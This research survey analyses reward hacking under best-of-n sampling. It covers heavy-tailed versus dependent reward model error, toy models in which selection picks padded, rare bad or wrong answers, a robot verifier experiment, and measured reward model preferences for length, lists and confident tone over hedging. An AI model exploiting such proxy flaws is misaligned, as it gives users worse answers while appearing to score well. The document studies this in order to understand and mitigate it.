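Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant, the project whose reward model produced the steep declines that Yu and colleagues reported. In the most relevant measurement, Kwa's team used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 2 7B-chat, an open chat model, and compared the sorted scores with what normal and exponential distributions would produce. The scores were roughly normal, with a longer tail on the low side, and the upper tail was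 lighter than exponential.

They also applied the Hill estimator, which averages the log ratios of the highest values to a cut-off. For a power-law tail, the estimate should settle as the cut-off rises. It did not settle for the Llama texts, so it gave no sign of a heavy tail.

Results were less clear for random text. The team generated 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The OpenAssistant model's scores looked normally distributed. Starling's scores included an outlier, and their plots were consistent with either a light or a heavy tail. Best-of-n samples from a language model, so the Llama texts are a better guide to it than random tokens are.

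Sampling can miss very rare high scores, so the researchers also ran an optimization algorithm that edits a sequence token by token to raise its reward. The best sequence it found scored only 2.24. Llama's log-probability of generating that sequence was about −1,340, so best-of-n would need around 10⁵⁸² samples to find it. This kind of search shows what reinforcement learning might eventually exploit, but it has little bearing on best-of-n.

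All of these measurements are of proxy reward, not error. If error is independent of gold reward, a heavy upper tail in the error would give the proxy one too, so finding none in the proxy rules it out in the error. If the two are dependent, low gold rewards could in principle cancel large errors, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. Sample size is also a limit. A glitch that affects one response in a hundred would have stood out among 16,000 texts, but one that affects one in 100,000 would probably not have appeared.

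A newer measurement appears at first to point the other way. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, sampled 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts and estimated a tail index for each prompt, using a version of the Hill estimator. The estimates ranged widely, from what they call light tails to heavy ones. But their reward scores lie between 0 and 1, so a power-law tail is impossible, and "heavy" has a different meaning. They model the gap between a response's score and the maximum by

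P(gap ≤ x) ≈ x^(1/κ),

where κ is the tail index. A large κ means that many responses crowd just below the maximum. A small κ means that few come near it. They set a reference value of κ to the median across prompts, and in this experiment it was 0.1. At that value, a response with half the gap is about 1,000 times rarer. The estimates show that the upper end of the score distribution differs greatly between prompts, which a pooled sample like that of Kwa and colleagues would blur. They are not evidence of heavy-tailed noise.

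The choice of scale complicates both measurements. Applying an increasing function to the scores doesn't change which response best-of-n selects, but it can change how heavy the tail is. For example, replacing Starling's roughly normal scores r with eʳ would make their distribution roughly lognormal and therefore heavy-tailed. Tail weight is relevant to the gold curve only on a scale where proxy reward equals gold reward plus independent noise. Nobody has shown that raw reward-model scores are on such a scale, or that one exists. A direct test would compare proxy and gold scores for the same responses and examine the errors.

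Kwa and colleagues concluded that the errors of open reward models are probably light-tailed. Since independent light-tailed error would not cause the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, they attribute that decline to dependence between error and gold reward. They allow for other explanations, including that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones do not. Another possibility is a temporary fall like the one in the glitch example, which light tails alone do not rule out. The evidence is somewhat against independent noise being the usual cause, but it comes from only two reward models.

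### A floor at the level of a single draw

Under independent noise of any shape, best-of-n never does worse on average than a single draw. If average gold reward falls below that of a single draw, independent noise cannot be the only cause. This test doesn't require measuring tails and doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

The proof treats best-of-n as a reweighting of responses. A response with gold reward V and noise Z gets the weight

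w = n·qⁿ⁻¹,

where q is the quantile of its score V + Z. The average weight over all responses is 1, and G(n) = E[V·w]. Now fix the noise at some value z. Among responses with that noise, a better response has a higher score, and so at least as large a weight. Two quantities that rise together have a non-negative covariance, which gives

E[V·w | Z = z] ≥ E[V | Z = z] · E[w | Z = z].

Because gold reward is independent of the noise, E[V | Z = z] is simply E[V]. Averaging over all values of z then gives

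G(n) ≥ E[V] · E[w] = E[V] = G(1).

The argument applies to each prompt separately, and therefore to any average over prompts. It requires no assumption about the tails, variance or mean of the noise. In the Cauchy example, gold reward falls back towards its starting level but stays above it.

If a gold curve ends below its start, then, the error must depend on gold reward. The BIG-Bench Hard curve of Yu and colleagues almost certainly ends below its start, and if so, independent noise could not have caused its collapse, however heavy the tail. We can't apply this test to their GSM8K and MATH-500 curves without the accuracy of a single draw.

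Researchers could apply the test to existing data with almost no extra work by reporting accuracy at n = 1 next to accuracy at the largest n. They would have to average over problems chosen in advance, since a set picked because its accuracy declined could end below its n = 1 accuracy by chance.

Passing the test would not establish that the noise is independent, because dependent error can also cause a decline that stops above the starting level. Even if the noise averages zero at every level of quality, selection can drive accuracy towards zero when incorrect answers have more widely spread scores than correct ones. This can happen even when correct answers score higher on average.

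## What kinds of non-independent error produce a peak and a decline?

Error that depends on gold reward can push the average gold reward of best-of-n below that of a single draw, which independent noise never does. But dependence alone doesn't guarantee the usual rise and fall. Some biased reward models make selection harmful from the second sample onwards, and others leave it helpful at every n. For a peak, average gold reward has to rise with the reward model's score over much of the ranking and then fall near the top. At least three kinds of error have this effect.

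### Linear bias gives no peak

Suppose that gold reward V, a feature L and noise Z jointly follow a normal distribution among the responses to one prompt, and that the proxy reward is

U = V + cL + Z.

The average of V at a given score is then a straight line in the score. Let eₙ be the average of the highest of n standard normal draws, which is 0 at n = 1, 1.54 at n = 10, 2.51 at n = 100 and 3.24 at n = 1,000. The gold curve is

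G(n) = E[V] + eₙ · Cov(V, U)/√Var(U).

Only eₙ depends on n, and it increases with n. Every increase in n therefore raises gold reward if its covariance with the proxy is positive and lowers it if the covariance is negative.

For example, suppose there is no noise, L is length, and V and L each have a variance of 1. Suppose also that their correlation is −0.6, so longer answers tend to be worse. The covariance is then 1 − 0.6c. With c = 0 the reward model is perfect, and gold reward reaches 2.51 at n = 100. With c = 1 it reaches only 1.12, so the bias removes more than half of the gain, but gold reward still keeps rising with n. With c = 2 gold reward falls from the start and is −0.31 at n = 100. At c = 5/3 the curve is flat, and no value of c gives a peak.

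Averaging over prompts doesn't produce a peak either. Each prompt contributes a constant plus some multiple of the same eₙ, so the average has that form too. A reward model that overrates long answers, combined with a tendency for long answers to be worse, therefore can't explain a peak unless the relation between score and quality is also nonlinear.

### Too much of a rewarded feature

The simplest source of a bend is a feature that the reward model rewards without limit but that harms the answer in excess. Let A be the quality of an answer's content and L its length relative to the ideal, both standard normal and independent of each other. The reward model adds them up, while gold reward penalizes any departure from the ideal length:

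proxy reward = A + L

gold reward = A − 0.3L².

Among answers with proxy reward u, A and L each have mean u/2 and variance 1/2. The average gold reward is therefore

u/2 − 0.3(u²/4 + 1/2) = −0.15 + 0.5u − 0.075u².

This is a parabola with its maximum at u = 10/3, about the 99th percentile of scores. Best-of-n gives these averages:

| n | Quality of content, A | Cost of length, 0.3L² | Gold reward |
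|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.74 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 2.39 | 0.33 |

The content of the winning answer improves with each row of the table. Length increases by the same amount as content quality, but the penalty for length grows with the square of length and eventually outweighs the improvement in content. Gold reward peaks near n = 80 and falls below that of a single draw after a little over a million samples.

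If we replace the penalty 0.3L² with 0.3L, the reward model favours length exactly as before, but gold reward never declines and is 1.24 at n = 100. Predicting a decline therefore requires knowing both how much the reward model favours length and how gold reward responds to extra length among the answers selected at large n.

This example also reproduces the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their gold curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain over a single draw stays within about 0.02 of d(1.03 − 0.28d) at every n in the table. This happens because the winning score grows roughly in proportion to d, and average gold reward is a parabola in the score. This mechanism could therefore have generated their curves, but the match is weak evidence that it did, because any error that bends average gold reward into a similar parabola would fit equally well, whether or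 not it involves length.

### Rare bad responses with very high scores

A reward model can also be accurate on almost everything and badly wrong about one rare kind of response. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is bad and outscores every ordinary response. Best-of-n returns a bad response whenever the sample contains one, which has probability

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

In this example, the other responses follow the earlier Gaussian case, in which gold reward and independent noise both have variance 1. The bad responses have a gold reward of −3, three standard deviations below the average.

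| n | Chance that a bad response wins | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.05 |
| 60 | 5.8% | 1.37 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.05 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | −3.00 |

Gold reward peaks near n = 60, when bad responses win only about one time in 17. By then, another sample improves the ordinary winner very little, so even a small increase in the chance that a very bad response wins cancels the improvement. If bad responses were ten times rarer, the peak would come near n = 400.

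Gold reward recovered from the rare glitch in the previous section because the glitch affected responses regardless of quality. Here only bad responses are overrated, so a larger sample contains no good overrated responses to select, and gold reward does not recover.

Such a flaw would barely affect the results of ordinary tests. A random pair of responses includes a bad one only 0.2% of the time, so the flaw can lower the reward model's accuracy on random pairs by at most 0.2 percentage points. Overrating one response in 1,000 by 10 points also adds only 0.1 to the mean squared error.

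Sriraman and Block rely on a similar intuition that outputs unlikely under the base policy are more prone to reward hacking. They propose a variant of best-of-n that limits how far selection can move from the base policy. It behaves roughly like the ordinary method until n reaches a chosen limit M, and its performance does not fall as n grows further. In the example, however, the danger depends on the total probability of the overrated class. The probability of a single response is a poor guide to this danger because almost every long answer is individually improbable.

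The peak could occur at almost any n, depending on the rate of bad responses, so we cannot tell from the turning point that Cobbe and colleagues found whether their verifier had this flaw.

### Wrong answers with more widely spread scores

For the third mechanism, Yano and colleagues treat best-of-n on problems with an answer key as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong answers with mean μw and standard deviation σw. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), so the winner depends mostly on the means when n is small and on the standard deviations when n is large. This mechanism requires neither a class of abnormal responses nor an average bias towards wrong answers.

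If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread, the two maxima are level when

μc + σc√(2 log n) = μw + σw√(2 log n).

Solving for n gives

n* = exp((μc − μw)²/(2(σw − σc)²)).

With a gap of 1 between the means, and spreads of 1.0 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, n* is about 259. It is very sensitive to the difference in spread. If the wrong answers have a spread of 1.5, n* falls to about 7. If they have a spread of 1.1, it rises to about 5 × 10²¹, far more samples than anyone could draw.

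Now set μc = 1 and μw = 0, the same values as the gold rewards for correct and wrong answers. The reward model then overrates neither kind of answer on average, and its only fault is that it is less consistent about wrong answers. The odds that an answer with score s is correct are

p/(1 − p) · σw/σc · exp(s²/(2σw²) − (s − 1)²/(2σc²)),

where p is the base policy's accuracy. With the spreads of 1.0 and 1.3, these odds rise until s is about 2.4 and then fall. If p = 50%, an answer is never more than 73% likely to be correct whatever its score, and answers with scores above about 4.6 are more likely to be wrong than right.

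In this example, accuracy rises from 50% to about 71% near n = 15, then falls to about 64% at n = 259 and about 43% at n = 10,000. The peak comes much earlier than n* because accuracy starts to fall well before the best wrong answer scores as high as the best correct one. Yano and colleagues likewise describe n* as the scale at which the wrong answers catch up with the correct ones, not as the exact best n, although they report that the two agreed well in their simulations.

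The means and spreads divide problems into four groups. The change from one sample to two is

2p(1 − p) · (P(correct answer outscores wrong answer) − ½),

so with normal scores accuracy initially rises if correct answers have the higher mean. The larger spread then determines where it ends. Yano and colleagues found that correct answers had the higher mean in 89% of cases. They also reported the shares for the second and fourth rows of the table below, and the other two shares follow by subtraction:

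| Higher mean score | Larger spread | Predicted accuracy as n grows | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises | 18% |
| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls | 71% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls | 10% |
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises | 1% |

The prediction for 71% of cases is a peak followed by a fall, yet average accuracy on the same collection of problems was still rising at n = 8,192. The distance to n* explains part of the discrepancy. These are the average figures for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model based on Qwen3, together with the n* that the formula gives for them:

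| Problems and language model | Mean, correct and wrong | Variance, correct and wrong | n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.4 and 2.5 | 2.2 and 7.5 | about 125 |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8.3 and 4.7 | 7.1 and 12 | very roughly 25,000 |
| MATH, Pythia-12B | −0.78 and −5.2 | 19 and 20 | beyond any possible sample |

The researchers published such figures for six reward models on each of the three sets of answers. Correct answers had the higher mean in all 18 combinations, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Both exceptions involve the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model on MATH. With answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, its variance was 35 for correct answers and 22 for wrong ones.

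Variance is also an imperfect guide to the upper tail, which alone determines the selected answer at large n. On GSM8K, the scores in the table have a long tail on the low side for both correct and wrong answers. Some of the extra variance of the wrong answers therefore comes from very low scores, which are never selected. Variance can also understate the upper tail of wrong answers. With Pythia-12B on MATH, the variances are almost equal, but the scores of wrong answers are skewed towards the high side and those of correct answers towards the low side. Wrong answers could therefore overtake correct ones at a much smaller n than the formula predicts.

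Real scores aren't reliably normal either. Yano and colleagues ran a standard goodness-of-fit test on the scores that the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model assigned to Pythia-12B's answers to MATH problems. The scores passed as normal for 45% of the sets of correct answers and 23% of the sets of wrong ones. Their general result doesn't require normal scores, since it depends on which group has the dominant upper tail. Gui and colleagues give a similar rule, in which the meaning of an extreme score depends on how fast its log-likelihood changes for each class of response. Both rules are more reliable for describing the gold curve at large n than for predicting the n at which it turns.

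Yano and colleagues also tried to use the mechanism to stop sampling before accuracy declines. Their method fits two normal distributions to the scores without an answer key, assumes that the one with the higher mean represents correct answers, and stops when n reaches the estimated n*. On the problems with visible reward hacking, it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy at a budget of 8,192 samples from 4.9% to 8.6%, recovering only about a third of the loss since the peak. Across all problems, it barely changed accuracy (39.4% compared with 39.5%) and used 28% fewer samples. The partial recovery is some evidence for the mechanism, but the rest of the loss could come from poor estimates of the spreads or from errors of another kind.

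### How many times can the gold curve turn?

Khalaf and colleagues derived the same four shapes for gold rewards of any kind. Gold reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, a pattern they call "reward grokking". The first version of their paper presents these as the only possibilities for any bounded gold reward, but the counterexample in the previous section shows that other shapes are possible. It also gives a rule for telling the four shapes apart by the slope of the regression curve at its two ends.

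The regression curve m(q) = q − q¹⁰ + q¹⁰⁰ breaks this rule. It always lies between 0 and 1, and best-of-n turns each power of q into a simple fraction:

G(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 100).

| n | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 |

Gold reward peaks at n = 4, falls until n = 26 and then rises towards 1. The regression curve slopes upwards at both ends, so the rule would wrongly predict that gold reward rises throughout.

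The mistake in the proof is subtle. The slope of the gold curve at n is a weighted average of

h(q) = m(q) · (1/n + log q),

with weights n·qⁿ⁻¹. For any particular n, h changes sign only once, from negative to positive. The researchers then invoke a theorem that such weighted averages cannot change sign more often, as n varies, than the function being averaged. But the theorem applies to one fixed function, and h changes with n. Gui and colleagues apply the same theorem to the increments of the regression curve, which don't depend on n. This proves the weaker limit in the previous section, which depends on how often the regression curve turns.

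A second turning point matters because Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm that searches for the single best n. On the curve in the table, it could choose n = 4, with a gold reward of 0.55, although 1,000 samples would give 0.92. In some of their runs with trained reward models, gold reward fell or stayed flat over small and medium n and then rose suddenly. So a decline measured only up to n = 30, or even n = 500, does not establish what happens at larger n.

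A separate experiment tested an error confined to the best responses. It used 60,000 generated summaries of a single Reddit post and treated a reward model's scores as gold. The artificial proxy agreed with gold except among the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of responses, where it reversed the order. As n increased towards 1,000, gold reward rose and then fell. Even with only the top 5% reversed, a softer selection rule that sometimes passes over the highest score did about 10% better than best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onwards.

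This experiment confirms that errors confined to the top of the ranking can cause a decline, but the planted error is fairly harmless. The highest proxy score goes to the worst response in the reversed group, and with a 5% reversal that response is still better than 95% of all summaries. If the reversed group stays at the top of the ranking, the winner's average true rank peaks at about the 96th percentile near n = 50 and then falls back to the 95th. Gold reward falls below the level of a single draw only if the top proxy scores go to responses that are worse than average, as in the rare bad class example.

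### Errors planted in a robot's verifier

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) planted more realistic errors in a robotics experiment and compared random errors with systematic ones. The experiment used a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposed n short sequences of actions. A physics simulator predicted the effects of each sequence over five control steps and scored it, half for safety and half for progress on the task. The robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence and then planned again.

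The researchers left the robot's own simulated world unchanged and introduced three kinds of error into the predictions. One added random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, to each coordinate of the predicted object positions. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The gold reward was the score from an accurate simulator. The researchers ran 60 task cases ten times each, with n up to 75.

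| Selection method | Tasks completed safely | Episodes with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| n = 75, accurate verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| n = 75, random noise in positions | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| n = 75, arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| n = 75, arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% |

Across the benchmark, best-of-75 did no worse than a single draw under any of the errors. Random noise removed almost all the benefit of selection, while the systematic errors removed less. This difference probably reflects the size of the errors more than their type. The progress score reaches its limit when an object moves 10 centimetres towards its goal, so noise of that size could easily hide the real differences between plans. The predicted score of the chosen plan exceeded its true score by 0.170 under random noise and by only about 0.006 under either systematic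 error.

Performance did decline on some groups of tasks:

- With random noise, safe completion on the easiest obstacle-avoidance tasks fell from 16 of 50 episodes at n = 30 to 10 of 50 at n = 75. The predicted score of the chosen plans rose, and their true score fell slightly. On a task of handing over a can of soda, completion fell from 50% at n = 5 to 10% at n = 75.
- With an arm that responded too weakly, violations on a banana-placing task rose from 40% at n = 5 to 80% at n = 50, although the robot placed the banana every time.
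- With an arm that responded too strongly, safe completion on the hardest human-safety tasks fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75. With 18 runs per task in place of ten, it fell from 77% to 64%.

Khattar and colleagues chose these groups after seeing the results, and the soda and banana figures come from only ten episodes at each n. In the human-safety tasks, the predicted score fell along with performance, so this decline doesn't fit the usual pattern of a proxy that keeps rising. A robot's early choices also determine which situations it faces later, so the scores at different n come from different situations.

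A more controlled comparison used saved decisions from the runs with random noise. The researchers removed every plan that the verifier predicted to be unsafe, then picked the remaining plan with the highest progress score. As the number of candidates grew from 5 to 75, the number of decisions where the chosen plan was actually unsafe rose from 95 to 161. The number of unsafe choices that the verifier had missed also rose under the systematic errors, from 17 to 50 in the weak arm and from 16 to 42 in the strong arm.

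An error can be random where it enters a verifier and still depend on quality in the score. Random noise in the positions has this effect. The safety score has a maximum of 0, which an accurate verifier gives every safe plan, so noise can lower a safe plan's safety score but never raise it. An unsafe plan starts below 0, and noise can raise its score by hiding the violation. This dependence doesn't make a decline inevitable, because safe plans may still be the majority at every score.

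## Do reward models favour length, formatting and confident tone?

The open reward models that researchers tested in 2025 and 2026 clearly favour lists and confident wording, but their preference for length is less consistent. One older model prefers long answers even when it can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, while several newer models, trained to avoid that preference, give lower scores to long solutions to maths problems. People also prefer lists, but not longer answers. Nobody seems to have measured how much people like a confident tone on the same responses.

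### Correlation and rewriting

The quickest way to look for a preference is to collect scored responses and compare the average score of those that have a feature with the average of those that lack it. For a feature such as length, researchers can correlate it with the score instead. The difference between the two averages has two parts:

difference = effect of the feature on the responses that have it + gap that would remain if they lost it.

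A reward model favours length, formatting or confident tone only if that feature itself raises the score. For example, suppose a reward model gives one point per correct fact and ignores length. If long answers contain five correct facts on average and short ones contain three, the long answers score two points higher on average, although padding an answer would not raise its score.

To test whether a reward model favours a feature such as length, a researcher can rewrite a response to change only that feature, then score both versions. If the rewrite changes nothing else, any difference in score comes from the feature. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between the feature and the score, which could also reflect differences in content.

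Rewriting a response to change one attribute often changes others too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) planted typos in film reviews that began with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to rewrite them so that they began with a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after GPT-4o changed the opening and also corrected the typos. Comparing the two scores directly would attribute the whole two-point increase to the change of first letter.

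The remedy is to rewrite the text twice and compare the two rewrites. When GPT-4o restored the opening vowel, the typos stayed corrected and the score was again −5.6, so the comparison correctly shows no effect. In general, suppose the score is f + h, where f depends on the feature and the unchanged content, and h depends on side effects such as corrected typos. Comparing an original with its rewrite includes the change in h. Two rewrites have the same kind of side effects, so the difference in h averages out to zero.

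This works if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewriting, and if f and h are additive. Both conditions are doubtful for length, because lengthening an answer tends to add claims and shortening it tends to remove them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a prompt told GPT-4o to make an answer longer and change nothing else. GPT-4o expanded a short sentence on the benefits of exercise by adding a recommended 30 minutes a day, a mention of cortisol and a good deal of technical vocabulary. A reader who prefers the longer version may be responding to any of these additions.

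Rewriting is still much better than reading two responses and guessing why one scored higher. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, asked GPT-4o for such guesses about three reward models, then tested each guess by adding the supposed cause to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Only 35% to 38% of the guesses passed both tests. Adding the supposed cause raised the score slightly less than half the time.

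### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023), an early study of length bias, found that reward models tend to score longer responses higher whether or not they are more helpful. Developers have since tried to remove this preference, and the best recent test shows that some of them overcorrected.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including the model that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. The other two are a model from AllenAI and an older OpenAssistant model based on DeBERTa, a small language model. Several of the five also produced gold curves described earlier.

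The researchers used GSM8K problems, where a solution can be made longer without changing whether it is correct. For each problem, they sampled a correct and an incorrect solution from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then had the same model expand each correct solution, which raised the average to 477 words. A reward model with no preference about length should choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether it sees the original or the expanded version.

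| Reward model | Correct solution wins, ordinary length | Correct solution wins, long version | Correlation of score and length, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |

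The DeBERTa model performs at chance when the solutions have similar lengths, so its 83.7% accuracy comes almost entirely from preferring the longer text. The other four models are less accurate when the correct solution is the longer one. The AllenAI model's accuracy falls by 25 percentage points in that case, to barely above chance.

Part of this penalty could be deserved. A small language model that nearly triples the length of a solution may add mistakes or tedious repetition, and Fein and colleagues rewrote each solution only once, so their comparison includes any such side effects. But clumsy padding in a correct solution is a poor reason to prefer one with a wrong final answer.

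The last column of the table shows that all five models give higher scores to longer responses on RewardBench 2, a broad collection of prompts and responses. This seems to contradict the findings above, but the correlations pool responses to different prompts, whose scores need not share a zero point. A pooled correlation can therefore reflect which prompts get long responses. It can also reflect real quality, since longer responses are often more complete.

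Best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt, and the correlation between score and length is much weaker among those. Fein and colleagues scored 64 responses to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. The absolute value of the within-prompt correlation averaged 0.10 across the five reward models, and 0.076 on GSM8K.

Reber and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in an earlier generation of reward models. Comparing averages gave much larger effects of length than double rewriting did, and they suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. NCSOFT had built a reward model to correct several biases of an earlier model, FsfairX. Measured by double rewriting, the new model had improved less on length than it appeared to, and it may have started to penalize complexity.

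A reward model's measured preference for length also depends on the responses used to measure it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) define a reward model's reliance on a set of features as the coefficients in the best linear prediction of its scores from those features over a chosen collection of responses. Unlike a plain correlation, each coefficient adjusts for the other features in the set. But the collection is part of the definition, so the same reward model can have a positive coefficient for length on one collection and a negative one on another.

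*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a default preference for verbose responses to value-laden questions, such as whether family is important. GPT-4o wrote the responses and rewrote each one in 16 combinations of style. The study tested two Skywork reward models with 8 billion parameters and four general language models acting as judges. Reward models that give long arithmetic lower scores may still favour long answers to value-laden questions, although the finding summarises all six systems, not the reward models alone.

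Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favoured longer answers more often than people did. They used double rewriting on answers to 100 everyday questions and scored the pairs with four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. On average, the reward models gave the longer version the higher score 60.1% of the time. Three people judged each pair, and the majority preferred the longer version 33.7% of the time.

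With about 90 usable pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the 26-point gap is too large to be sampling error. The verdicts on individual pairs are less reliable. The researchers measured agreement by counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as ⅔. Three raters choosing at random between the two versions would average 75% on this scale. The actual raters reached 71.9% on length, though votes for a tie may have lowered that figure. People therefore tend to prefer the shorter version overall but disagree about which pairs it is better in. Even a perfect reward model's preferences would often differ from such a majority verdict.

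Not every model has a length preference of either kind. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* includes one with almost no gap. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) reports that adding a training penalty removed reward models' length preference in a rewriting test.

### Lists, paragraphs and bold text

Reward models and people both favour structured answers. In the double-rewriting experiment of Bharadwaj and colleagues, the reward models scored the more structured version, typically a list, higher 89.5% of the time. Human raters preferred it at about the same rate, and the two sides disagreed on only about one pair in seven. The paper's appendix prints the prompt for removing flattery under the heading for removing structure. This is probably a copying error, since the strong preference on both sides suggests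 that the versions did differ in structure.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) examines other kinds of formatting. It divides pairs of responses from RewardBench, an older test of reward models, by whether the better response has more or less of a given feature. A reward model that gives higher scores for the feature should be more accurate when the better response has more of it.

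| Reward model | Better response longer / shorter | More / fewer paragraphs | More / fewer exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.1% / 77.9% | 93.2% / 75.6% | 90.8% / 71.1% |
| GRM, 2B | 89.9% / 89.3% | 92.8% / 90.7% | 94.3% / 85.6% |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 96.7% / 95.7% | 97.8% / 93.9% | 97.9% / 90.7% |

A gap between the two figures may mean that one group of pairs is harder, rather than that the model has a preference. But all three reward models judged the same pairs, and GRM's overall accuracy (89.0%) is close to that of FsfairX (86.7%). Harder pairs can't easily explain why FsfairX's accuracy falls 17 points when the better response is shorter, while GRM's falls less than one. FsfairX therefore probably favours long responses with many paragraphs, though length and paragraph count usually increase together and the sorting can't separate their effects. All three models do worse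 when the better response has fewer exclamation marks.

The same study has almost no evidence on bold text. When the better response had less bold text, every reward model scored either 66.7% or 100%, which suggests that this group contained only three pairs.

RM-Bench is a harder test that sets style against substance. INF-ORM chose the better response 92.8% of the time when it was also the more stylish one, but only 52.4% of the time when the worse response was more stylish. FsfairX's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 49.8% and GRM's from 86.7% to 45.7%. INF-ORM's accuracy dropped despite its 70 billion parameters and its first-place ranking on RewardBench. Length accounts for much of this effect, since a correction based on length alone reversed the pattern for FsfairX.

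Shinoda and colleagues also give an example of how small such a preference can be. Asked why leaves change colour in autumn, one response correctly said that chlorophyll fades and reveals other pigments. A longer response, full of bold text, credited a made-up "autumn hormone". FsfairX scored the wrong response −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the wrong response has only a 50.4% chance of being preferred, but best-of-n would still return it because its score is higher.

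### Confident tone

Leng and colleagues, in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), attached confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to responses and recorded how reward models scored them. They found that reward models trained on preferences are commonly biased against expressions of uncertainty. Fein and colleagues confirmed this on the five models above, using more than 27,000 questions from four collections. They compared answers that began "The answer is" with the same answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

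A direct correct answer deserves a higher score than a hedged one, but the researchers hold that a hedged correct answer should still score higher than a wrong one, and that a hedged wrong answer should score higher than a confident wrong one. All five reward models fell short of this standard. Hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

| Reward model | Average loss of accuracy from hedging, in points | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong one, GSM8K | The same, PlausibleQA |
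|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | 32.0% | 40.1% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 30.6 | 25.4% | 24.4% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 23.1 | 47.1% | 62.8% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 27.1 | 26.5% | 66.8% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 22.6 | 35.1% | 77.7% |

A few words of doubt made all five models prefer the wrong answer more often than not on a multiple-choice version of GSM8K. On PlausibleQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, three of the five still usually chose the correct answer.

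A bias against hedging does more harm if it persists on questions the reward model judges incorrectly, and for most of the models it hardly weakens on those questions. On GSM8K, the Llama-based Skywork model preferred the direct form of the correct answer in 100% of cases, both on questions it otherwise judged correctly and on those it got wrong. On PlausibleQA the figures were 98.8% and 87.2% respectively. The AllenAI model is an exception on PlausibleQA, where it preferred the hedged form of a wrong answer 62.6% of the time. On the questions it got wrong, it preferred the direct form of the correct answer in only 23.5% of cases.

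The hedged form is seven words longer, so the newer models' tendency to score longer answers lower might contribute to the penalty. That can't be the whole explanation, because the DeBERTa model scores longer answers higher and still penalizes hedging. A more serious limitation is that the test uses one fixed phrase in front of very short answers, while long responses convey confidence in many other ways.

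A second test replaced the phrase with a label of low, medium or high confidence at the end of the correct answer. Ideally a reward model would prefer "high" on questions it can judge and "low" on those it can't. The correlation between the preferred label and the reward model's own accuracy was 0.35 for the Llama-based Skywork model, 0.27 for the AllenAI model and 0.18 for the larger Qwen-based one. It was 0.07 for the smallest Skywork model and zero for the DeBERTa model.

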